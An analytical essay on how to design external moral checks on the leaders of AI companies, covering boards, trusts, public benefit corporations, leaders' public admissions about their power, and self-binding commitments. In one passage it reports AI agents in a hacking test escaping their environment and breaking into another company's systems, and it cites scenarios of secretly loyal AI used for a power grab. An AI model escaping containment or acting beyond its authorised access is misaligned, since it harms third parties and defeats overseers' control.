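# External moral checks on the leader of a powerful technical project: how to design them and how they fail

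## What an external moral check is and what it must be able to do

An external moral check is a person or body outside a leader's command whose task is to question, expose, stop or remove him when he acts wrongly. Banking and spaceflight have older checks of a similar kind. Bank supervisors work inside banks and can freeze a product or block a dividend. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) presents both as models for companies that build artificial intelligence.

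AI companies matter here because some of their leaders say that nobody should hold the power they hold. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned in September 2026 that power might concentrate in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Such a warning doesn't bind the person who gives it, and it can affect what he does only if someone else is able to act on it.

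### Leader, external, moral

The leader is the person with the most practical control over a technical project, whatever their title. This is usually the chief executive, but it can be a founder who has given up that title and kept the deciding votes. Legal authority is a poor guide to who that is. OpenAI's directors used their authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week.

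A moral check is external when the checker is outside the leader's command, and where the checker works matters little. A consultant in another city whom the leader pays monthly is still under his command, because he can end the contract after one unwelcome letter. A reviewer who works in the laboratory may be outside it if someone else pays her and only someone else can dismiss her. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce the test to two questions: who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension?

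"Moral" here refers to wrongs that the leader does to other people, such as deceiving the directors or punishing critics. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports an allegation by Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, that its members learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

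A moral check also exists partly to find out whether anyone has been reckless with other people's safety. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps, so any moral question concerns the choices people made beforehand. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates critical of OpenAI, points out that the company's own responders had linked suspicious agent activity to the test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. Outsiders cannot tell from that whether anyone was reckless or made an honest misjudgement.

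The most serious case is a leader who uses the technology to gain power for himself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next system and begins to use it for his own purposes. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have written about AI systems built to be secretly loyal to one person. According to the summary of their work in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the greatest risk comes from leaders within AI projects, especially where they have replaced their employees with such systems. Both accounts describe hypothetical scenarios.

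Financial and technical controls would miss much of this. Suppose a leader tells his directors that a model passed a safety test that nobody ran. The accounts balance, the off switch works, and the model may turn out to be harmless, so neither an auditor nor an engineer has anything to report. But the leader has lied to the people whose job is to judge him. Conversely, a moral check need not cover every financial mistake. If he openly spends too much on a data centre, that is a matter for his investors.

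### Boards, parents, benefit corporations and trusts

Most of the checks that AI companies have built use four legal forms, and the names promise more than the forms deliver.

A board of directors sets a company's priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board. Many directors work part-time and, as Schuett and colleagues note, rely on management for their information. The board therefore judges the leader largely on evidence that he and his staff supply.

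A nonprofit parent is an organisation with a stated purpose and no owners that controls a business. The OpenAI Foundation is the best-known example. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company's shares after the restructuring of October 2025, but special rights let it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people govern both. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, have no vote on the company's board.

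A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that also commits to some public good. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. But under the same section, a director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Brian Israel, then general counsel of the AI company Anthropic, told Time in 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue.

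There is little case law on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. Delaware created the form in 2013, but its Court of Chancery first ruled on those duties on 29 July 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Without such a rule, directors of a public benefit corporation may restrain a leader for moral reasons, but little requires them to.

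In a trust, trustees hold property or powers that they must use for a written purpose. The trustees of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company and choose four of its seven directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and have to work through the directors they choose.

### Why a founder-led AI laboratory is a hard case

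Every chief executive knows more about his company than his overseers do. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another, knows things the other cannot see, and may want something different. In an AI laboratory the hidden facts are also highly technical, and they often concern systems that nobody outside has used. The leader may even control the people who interpret them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) found that OpenAI's chief executive appointed the internal safety group on which its board relied for warnings. That was before the restructuring, but the concern remains. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

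Employees and investors also depend on the leader. Employees hold shares that may lose value if he leaves, and investors have backed him in particular. The witnesses a checker needs are often those who would lose most from a finding against him.

Competition puts pressure on leaders to keep going, whatever their character, because a laboratory that slows down cannot make its rivals do the same. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A leader can sincerely believe that every month of delay helps someone less careful take the lead. The checker then has to overrule a person acting in good faith, which is harder than overruling someone with bad motives, and the leader's argument will sometimes be right.

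Those who bear the harm may have no vote, as Hugging Face had none at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Time that the risks of AI models are externalities, meaning costs that fall on others and the market does not charge to the company causing them.

Founder control complicates this because there is a decent argument for it. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The company's filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If investors would push for speed, founders who can outvote them may protect everyone else, but those founders can also outvote shareholders who object on moral grounds. Giving some of the power to trustees shifts the problem to the choice of trustees, which Kevin Frazier, a law scholar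 interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), called "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

Few companies had gone this far a year earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 AI providers and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. Under most of the policies, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. Published policies are weak evidence about what happens in a real dispute, but companies have little reason to understate their oversight in them.

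### From private advice to dismissal

The mildest check is a private adviser, such as a former colleague whom the leader calls before a hard decision. The adviser may speak more bluntly than anyone at work dares to. But the leader chose the adviser and can stop calling, and nobody else will know what advice the leader rejected.

An advisory ethics board gives moral advice that the leader may ignore. Its members can create some publicity by publishing their views or resigning in protest. The board also risks enabling ethics washing, where a company uses it to gain credit without changing its decisions.

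An outside reviewer examines the project and reports on it, as a financial auditor does. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with an employee's access. A reviewer can reveal facts that the leader would rather keep private, but someone else has to act on them.

A veto lets the checker stop a particular decision, such as the release of a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases, and Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay. A veto written into a contract gives limited protection because, as Schuett and colleagues observe, a company that overrides it is legally liable only for breach of contract. A veto also leaves the leader in his post, where he can propose the same plan again a month later.

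Removal power is the power to dismiss the leader, directly or by choosing the directors who can. It can address conduct that a veto cannot, such as a habit of lying to the board, which involves no single decision to block. Removal is also the most disruptive power to use, so its holders may wait until very late.

This ranking is based on formal power, which can go unused. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on the theory of responsive regulation, in which mild measures work only while people believe harsher ones could follow. On that view, an adviser's warning carries more weight when a body that can dismiss the leader backs it.

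### The four requirements

A check of any form works only if the people running it learn of the leader's conduct, are willing to object and have the power to act, and if the check can survive the leader's attempt to undo it. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that control means identifiable people can detect a problem, challenge the decision and stop it, and have the information, authority, independence and time to do so. They concede that governance theory does not prove their proposals would work. The case for the four requirements is mostly logical, because a leader can get past a check that fails to meet any one of them.

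In a hypothetical laboratory, the founder wants to release a model on Friday. Outside testers have asked for six more weeks because the model gave usable advice on making a poison, but the founder plans to say publicly that the testers are satisfied. The only check on him is a committee of three.

Suppose the committee is fearless, can block any release, and has a charter that nobody can change without its consent. But all its papers come through the founder's chief of staff, who leaves out the testers' request, and the members read about the poison in a newspaper the following week. The committee can't act on conduct it doesn't know about, and finding out late is nearly as useless as not finding out. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody there understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The early signs were already worth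 reporting, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the company had told its Safety and Security Committee about them.

Suppose the committee does receive the testers' letter and has the same powers and charter, but two of its members have known the founder for twenty years and the third expects the founder to back her next company. They ask for clarification, record that they asked, and let the release go ahead. This committee lacks only the willingness to object, which no charter can supply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's safety commitments could matter a great deal if board members took them seriously, or could be "just the words on paper". Kolter's two requests for delay are some evidence of seriousness, although the public does not know what prompted them.

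Power is the easiest of the four to verify, because someone has to write it down. The committee might read the letter and object unanimously the same day, with its members' seats secure and its budget safe for ten years. But if its charter only obliges the founder to "consider" its opinion, he can do so and still release the model the next day.

In the last version, the committee knows, objects and blocks the release. The block holds over the weekend, but the founder controls enough votes to rewrite the charter, and on Monday he abolishes the committee and releases the model. Older institutions have guarded against this with protected terms and separate funding. Caputo points to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms, can be removed only for cause, and do not depend on Congress for their budget.

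A designer cannot maximise all four, because they conflict. Schuett and colleagues expect a board outside the company to be more independent but slower to get information and to learn how the company works. A board of employees hears things sooner, but senior management can disband it at will. A checker on good terms with the leader gets more information but finds it more awkward to use that information against him. Companies are also likely to resist a body whose decisions bind them, so leaders may be least willing to accept the strongest designs.

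## What a leader's admission that he fears his own power shows

Heads of AI companies have said in public that their power worries them, but hardly any of the well-known statements express self-distrust in the strict sense, meaning a leader's belief that he may misuse his power or misjudge his own conduct. A leader who admits to this worry grants a point that other chief executives would dispute, but he may still be harder to check than he seems.

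### What Altman, Amodei and Musk have said

In March 2024, four months after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and lost the fight that followed, the podcaster Lex Fridman told him that whoever built AGI first would gain a lot of power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can match human intelligence.) Fridman then asked, "Do you trust yourself with that much power?"

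In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman said that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI, that governments needed to set rules, and that he had never wanted super-voting control, meaning extra votes that would let him overrule other owners. He conceded that the board's legal power to fire him, which he had offered as a reassurance in 2023, "didn't quite work" in practice, and he called this a governance failure. He now found it harder to offer that reassurance, though he still defended his own part in the affair.

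Altman made a more personal statement in a blog post on 10 April 2026. He was responding to a critical New Yorker profile published a few days earlier and to an attack during the night, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, and wrote that he had handled himself badly in the conflict with the old board.

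He also compared the struggle over AGI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts most of those who touch it. According to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, the ring stood for "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not the technology. His remedy, reported in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring".

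In his best-known remark, Amodei told Anderson Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. He gave this as one reason he had always argued for regulation. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

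Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and runs the carmaker Tesla, has been more specific than either of them and has given a number. In January 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes before making the company a leader in AI and robotics, a share he called "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". That month he also told analysts that shareholders should be able to oust him if he went "bonkers", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he wants more power over Tesla* (2024). He repeated the point in July 2025, using the word "crazy" (Gerut, *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla*, 2025), and in October, using the word "insane" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan*, 2025).

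Musk was seeking more votes each time. He made the October remark while pleading for a pay plan that, as Fortune (2025) calculated, could raise his stake from 13% to nearly 29%. Gerut notes that Tesla's bylaws then required two-thirds of all outstanding shares to approve a shareholder measure. If Musk held 25% and voted against such a measure, it would need the support of about 89% of everyone else's shares. Tesla's board could still have dismissed him, but shareholders would have had little chance of forcing it to.

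### Fear of oneself and objection to private power

Amodei's remark is an objection to private power. A person can make it while fully trusting his own judgement, just as an honest judge may think that nobody should try their own case. Good laws that bind every AI company should satisfy that objection. Fear of one's own conduct is a different belief and calls for a different remedy, because those laws might do nothing about a chief executive who misleads his directors or punishes a critic. A leader who fears that he may do such things needs somebody who watches him in particular and can act without his agreement.

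Altman has mostly made the milder claim as well. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published sixteen days after the ring post, he writes that democratic processes, not AI companies alone, should settle key decisions about AI. He invites criticism of every decision OpenAI makes, but he names no body with authority over him. He also expects the principles to change, and promises only to be open about when and why.

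A warning about concentrated power can also be aimed at a competitor. In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared control of AI by a handful of companies or people, and that those most frightened of the technology might bring this about by trading liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. If that reading is right, Altman feared Amodei's power rather than his own.

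Altman comes closer to self-distrust in the April post, where he lists his faults, including an aversion to conflict that he says caused great pain for OpenAI. But these are past faults, and the remedy of giving millions of people access to AI doesn't address them, since it won't make him treat his directors better.

Musk does talk about his own future conduct, but only about the case in which he goes insane, and everyone agrees that an insane chief executive should go. His formula doesn't help shareholders deal with a more likely problem, a leader who listens a little less each year without ever clearly going mad.

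One has to look below the leader to find an unhedged admission. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both "within myself" and in the organisation.

### Does power change the people who hold it?

Psychologists have tested whether power corrupts, with mixed results. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis asked 28 students to each manage four workers in a simulated company. The workers did not exist, so he could show every manager the same output. Half of the managers could raise pay, cut it or dismiss people, while the rest could only persuade. The managers with real powers tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work, and credited the workers' effort to their own control. They also preferred to keep more distance from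 the workers. Differences in the workers' performance can't explain these results, but 28 students in a short exercise are weak evidence of how someone who has run a company for ten years will behave.

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues studied whether power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. In their first experiment, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Each then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About a third of those who wrote about having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of those who wrote about someone having power over them. Two other experiments, on guessing what others know and on reading emotions in faces, had similar results.

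*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the forehead test with 20 university participant pools and an online sample, and found almost no difference between the groups. Power may have no such effect. Or a few minutes spent remembering power may be a poor substitute for having it, in which case much of the laboratory research on power has the same problem.

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues examined which people power changes. They measured moral identity, which is how much traits such as fairness and compassion matter to a person's self-image. One of their two studies surveyed 173 working adults. In the other, 102 students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. They then took between zero and ten points from a shared pool, and each point improved their own chance in a $100 lottery. Students who wrote about an ordinary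 day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and students with a strong one took about 5.5.

So power may bring out a person's existing character, and a decent leader may even behave better for having it. This finding needs careful handling because a leader could quote it in his own defence. The study comes from a single team, uses the same kind of memory exercise as Galinsky's, and appears to lack a replication on the scale of *Many Labs 3*. It also relies on people's ratings of their own morality, which a chief executive facing a sceptical board has far more reason to inflate than a student filling in an anonymous form.

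The best-known work on long tenure at the top is David Owen and Jonathan Davidson's *Hubris Syndrome* (2009). Owen trained in medicine before he became British foreign secretary, and Davidson is a psychiatrist. They examined the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years for a pattern of 14 signs that appears after someone gains power and usually fades when he loses it. The signs include contempt for advice and a belief that one answers to history or God much more than to colleagues or voters. To meet the standard, a leader had to show at least three signs, including one from a group of five that no recognised personality disorder shares. David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush met it.

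It would be a mistake to use hubris syndrome as a diagnosis. Psychiatry's standard manuals do not list it, Owen and Davidson worked from public and biographical material without examining anyone, and Owen had worked in politics alongside several of the people he judged. They also had no comparison group of powerful people who stayed humble for reasons that could be studied. Still, contempt for advice is a plausible enough danger that a designer should plan for it, because a leader with that trait would dismiss a private adviser when he most needed one.

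### Does admitting a weakness protect against it?

Someone who knows he has a weakness might be expected to guard against it. *The Restraint Bias* (2009), by Loran Nordgren, Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt, offers some support for this. Restraint bias is the tendency to overrate one's own ability to resist temptation. In one experiment, the researchers gave a few dozen smokers a sham test and told them, at random, that they had high or low self-control. The smokers then watched a film about smoking and could earn money by not lighting up. The closer they kept the cigarette, the more they could earn, with the least for leaving it in another room and the most for holding it unlit between their lips. Those told they had high self-control tended to keep the cigarette closer, and about a third of them smoked, compared with roughly one in nine of the others.

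This result favours the humble leader, but the smokers who doubted themselves did better because they left the cigarette further away. A leader who admits he fears his power but leaves his powers unchanged is like a smoker who tells the experimenter he is weak and then puts the cigarette in his mouth. The samples were also small, and nobody in the experiment announced his weakness to an audience that might admire him for it.

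Admiring a leader for this admission could make him behave worse. Moral licensing is the idea that doing something good, or being seen to, frees people to behave worse afterwards. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave Princeton students a chance to reject crudely sexist statements. Those who rejected them, above all the men, were then more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited a man better. On this view, a leader who has admitted that he fears his own power may feel that he has proved his good character and worry less about his next decision.

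The strength of the evidence for moral licensing depends on which studies one counts. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found an average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. But a year earlier, Blanken and colleagues had tried three times to reproduce another team's well-known licensing experiment and failed each time. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected the combined data for journals' preference for positive results and produced estimates between roughly zero and 0.18, depending on the method. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a later paper by Rotella and colleagues, reported that the effect was larger when other people were watching. Leaders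 make their admissions to large audiences, so the risk may be real for them even if the average effect is tiny. But none of these experiments tested a confession like Altman's, so a designer should treat licensing only as a possibility.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore is closer to the leader's case, because some of its advisers had a conflict of interest to disclose. In an experiment with 147 students, some guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen briefly from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about the conflict and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough,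 and their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who did not know.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel that giving fair warning entitles them to take advantage. Either could apply to a leader who has told everyone that he shouldn't have so much power. Like the guessers, a director who hears him say "I am a flawed person" can't tell from that how much to discount the next safety briefing.

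That result is limited to advisers who could disclose their conflict of interest but could not get rid of it. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and found that having to disclose it led more of them to turn it down. A chief executive who says he fears his own power usually has a similar choice, because he can decline extra votes or agree to directors he does not choose.

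### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call statements like these cheap talk, meaning that they require no sacrifice from the speaker, can't be verified, and commit him to nothing. Cheap talk can still be believable when interests align, as when two drivers approaching a narrow bridge trust each other's gestures because neither wants a crash. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows that messages become vaguer as interests diverge, and in its main example the listener learns nothing once they diverge past a certain point. A leader who wants freedom to act and a public that wants protection from him may well be past that point, since a leader who plans to behave well and one who doesn't would both give the same interview.

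A listener learns more from a costly signal, provided that it costs a dishonest leader sufficiently more than an honest one. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose a leader gains B when others trust him, and a signal costs an honest leader *h* and a dishonest one *d*. The signal separates the two when *h* < B < *d*, because then only the honest leader finds it worth sending.

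Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a leader, whether he is honest or dishonest. Neither kind loses anything by giving a speech, so both would give it. Each might lose 4 by making a large donation, and both would still make it. But if independent directors had the power to dismiss him, an honest leader might lose 3, because they could misjudge him, while a dishonest one might lose 15, because they would probably find him out. Only the honest leader would agree to give them that power. This third signal is informative because of the gap between 3 and 15. The honest leader loses more by donating than by giving directors the power to dismiss him, yet the public learns nothing about him from the donation.

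Anthropic's conduct shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge what a leader gives up by warning about his own power. In February 2026 the company announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation. The gift costs far more than an interview, and rules that the group helped to pass could bind Anthropic too. But Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had already accused people raising the alarm about AI attacks of wanting "regulatory capture", or rules written to suit the companies they govern. He argued that such rules would drive freely available models off the market. Amodei has also told Fortune that businesses value trust and reliability. If LeCun is right, Anthropic gains from both the warnings and the rules, and neither shows whether its leader is sincere.

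Amodei denies that any of this is "safety theater". He told CBS News that some of what he says can be checked already and that the rest will depend on the future. That is a fair answer about AI's risks but not about his own conduct, because accurate forecasts about AI are no evidence of how he would treat a director who opposed him.

The model has two relevant weaknesses. First, a refusal does not prove bad intent, because an honest leader may refuse a strong check if he believes his replacement would be more reckless. Second, a signal can only reveal what the leader intends now. A leader who means well today would gladly accept the check, even if power will change him in five years. His acceptance is little evidence of what he will be like then, but it leaves the check in place for when it is needed.

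### Telling a useful admission from a reputational one

Even an admission that commits a leader to nothing can do some good if other people use it. Employees may hesitate to accuse a leader of wanting too much power, but it is easier to quote his own words back to him. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's co-founders, did this to Musk in September 2017, while the founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company. In an email titled "Honest Thoughts", quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they reminded Musk that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI. They wrote that his conduct in the negotiation had shown them "that absolute control is extremely important to you".

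OpenAI published these messages while Musk was suing it, so it had a strong reason to choose ones that made him look bad. But according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and Sutskever also wrote in the email that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

According to a timeline by OpenAI (2024), the founders rejected Musk's terms that same month. His earlier statement gave them something to hold him to, but they could refuse because he needed their agreement. Altman became chief executive despite the doubts in the same email. A leader's admission can make it easier to object, but it doesn't give anyone the power to enforce the objection.

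When a leader says that he distrusts himself, it matters what he gave up, to whom, and whether he can take it back. In his 2024 podcast answer, Altman forgoes super-voting control, which has some value because others can outvote him without it. But he says that he never had such control, he handed it to nobody, and the answer would not stop him from accepting it later. Anthropic cannot recover the $20 million it gave, but the gift gives nobody authority over Amodei unless a law eventually follows. Amodei's statement that the company's trust can have him removed is more useful because it identifies a power and the people who hold it, and readers can check the documents to see whether he and his co-founders could undo it.

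Musk's remarks on Tesla are the weakest example, because he was asking for more voting power and offered to give up none. His other large company, SpaceX, suggests what he chooses when he is free to choose. It filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, seven months after he told Tesla's investors that they should be able to fire him if he went insane. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) reports that he held 85% of SpaceX's votes. Under the filing, only a majority of the Class B shares can remove him, and he owns most of those.

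## Turning the admission into a written commitment

A leader who fears his own later conduct can write down in advance what he must not do and give other people the means to stop him. This is self-binding, or limiting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly. Writing the promise is easy, but he also has to make sure he can't release himself from it once keeping it requires giving up something he wants.

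### Binding a later self

The economist Thomas Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management*, described smokers who carry no cigarettes, so that they have to beg for each one, and overeaters who have their jaws wired shut. He wrote that such a smoker behaves like two people, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. The first may be in charge most of the time, but the second needs control only occasionally to spoil the plan. A leader has the same problem, since one bad week is long enough to release an unsafe model or force out the only director who objects.

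The usual illustration of this idea comes from the philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In Elster's definition, a person binds himself when he acts now to make a particular later choice more likely. The act must start a process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. It must also be easier than resisting the temptation later. Ulysses could rely on his crew because they couldn't hear the song, but a director whose shares would double in value on the release of the next model would be tempted too.

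Schelling also described a cocaine clinic in Denver that came close to a complete design for such a commitment. A patient could write a letter confessing to drug use, leave it with the clinic and agree to random laboratory tests. A doctor might address his letter to the state medical board and ask it to revoke his licence. If a test found cocaine, the clinic sent the letter. The patient had no say in the test result, and he had handed over the letter on a day when he wanted to stay clean.

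No outside party enforces most leaders' promises. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody can owe a binding duty to himself alone, because whoever can bind can also release. If a chief executive promises to consult an ethicist before every release, he can excuse himself on the morning of the release. Publicity helps a little, because breaking a public promise is embarrassing. The choice of starting date may also help. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling (1980) observed that more people succeed in giving up smoking on New Year's Day than on April Fool's Day, although relapses are also common in January.

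Courts seldom enforce a promise that a person makes to himself. Schelling's lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) discuss the law's role in self-control, and a review of his work in Partisan Review (1984) notes that nobody can sentence his overeating self to a "fat farm" against that self's will. A leader will get more help from the law if he makes his promise to someone else, such as a trustee, who then has a right to enforce it.

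### Binding oneself and binding other people

Many writers have treated a political constitution as a nation binding itself, as Ulysses did. Elster came to doubt this. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he partly credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Stephen Holmes writes in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012) that the Ulysses story does little to explain democratic constitutions, and that even Elster now accepts this. In a later essay, *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster asks whether legislatures that write constitutions bind themselves or bind others to gain more freedom for themselves.

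The same doubt applies to company charters. If a founder adopts a rule that safety must always come before profit, but he decides what safety requires, the rule's main effect may be to protect him from investors. A rule that two-thirds of the directors must approve every release takes no power from him if he chooses the directors. A reader can test any such document by asking what the leader could do before he signed it that he can't do afterward.

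Seip's remark is also encouraging, because while a dieter has to recruit someone to care about his diet, directors, employees and the public already have reasons to want limits on a powerful leader. They can act on his weakness without having it explained to them, provided they have the authority.

### Psychiatric self-binding directives

The closest existing practice comes from psychiatry. A self-binding directive is a document in which a patient, while well, consents to compulsory care in a later crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) explains that it can cover both admission to hospital and treatment there. The directives suit bipolar disorder because severe episodes come and go. A patient who has been through several may know that he stops sleeping, then starts giving money away, then refuses treatment because he has never felt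 better. He can write these signs down and ask his doctors to overrule the refusal.

The patient chooses the signs, but other people decide whether they have appeared. Clinicians make the first judgement, and in the Netherlands a judge also has to authorise the compulsory care. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

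*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed written answers from 565 people with the condition, recruited through the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Some 82% endorsed the directives, most of them mainly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. About 12% rejected them. Some doubted that the directives would work in practice or feared for their human rights, and others held that their thinking when unwell was valid. Because the respondents were volunteers giving their view of an idea, the study is good evidence that many people with the illness want such a tool but weak evidence that it works.

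A leader's case is harder. The patient has been through earlier episodes and can describe them, while the leader may fear something he has never done. The patient also recovers and can then say whether the doctors were right, but a leader who is slowly changed by power may never return to the state of mind in which he signed. The leader may also employ the people responsible for checking him, which is rarely true of a patient and his psychiatrist.

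The people who thought their judgement was valid when they were ill raise an objection to all self-binding, which is that the later self may be right. The reviewer in Partisan Review mentions a person who agrees that others should put him to death if his mind deteriorates, and whose deteriorated self then pleads to live. Few people would side with the earlier self. The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* opens with a passage in which Spinoza cites the Book of Daniel as evidence that Persian kings could not repeal their own laws. But in that story, officials manoeuvre King Darius into signing a decree, and he then has to throw Daniel to the lions although he wants to save him.

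A leader who says that circumstances have changed may have learned something, or he may be giving in to the temptation the commitment was meant to guard against. He is badly placed to tell which, so a good commitment has someone else decide.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risk, shows what happens when whoever makes a promise also decides that question. The policy governs the company's models, not its leader's character, but it contained an unusually explicit pledge of self-restraint. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures, except in extreme emergencies caused by a reckless rival. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that the second version widened this exception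 to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

The pledge had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to such misuse without something very like the policy.

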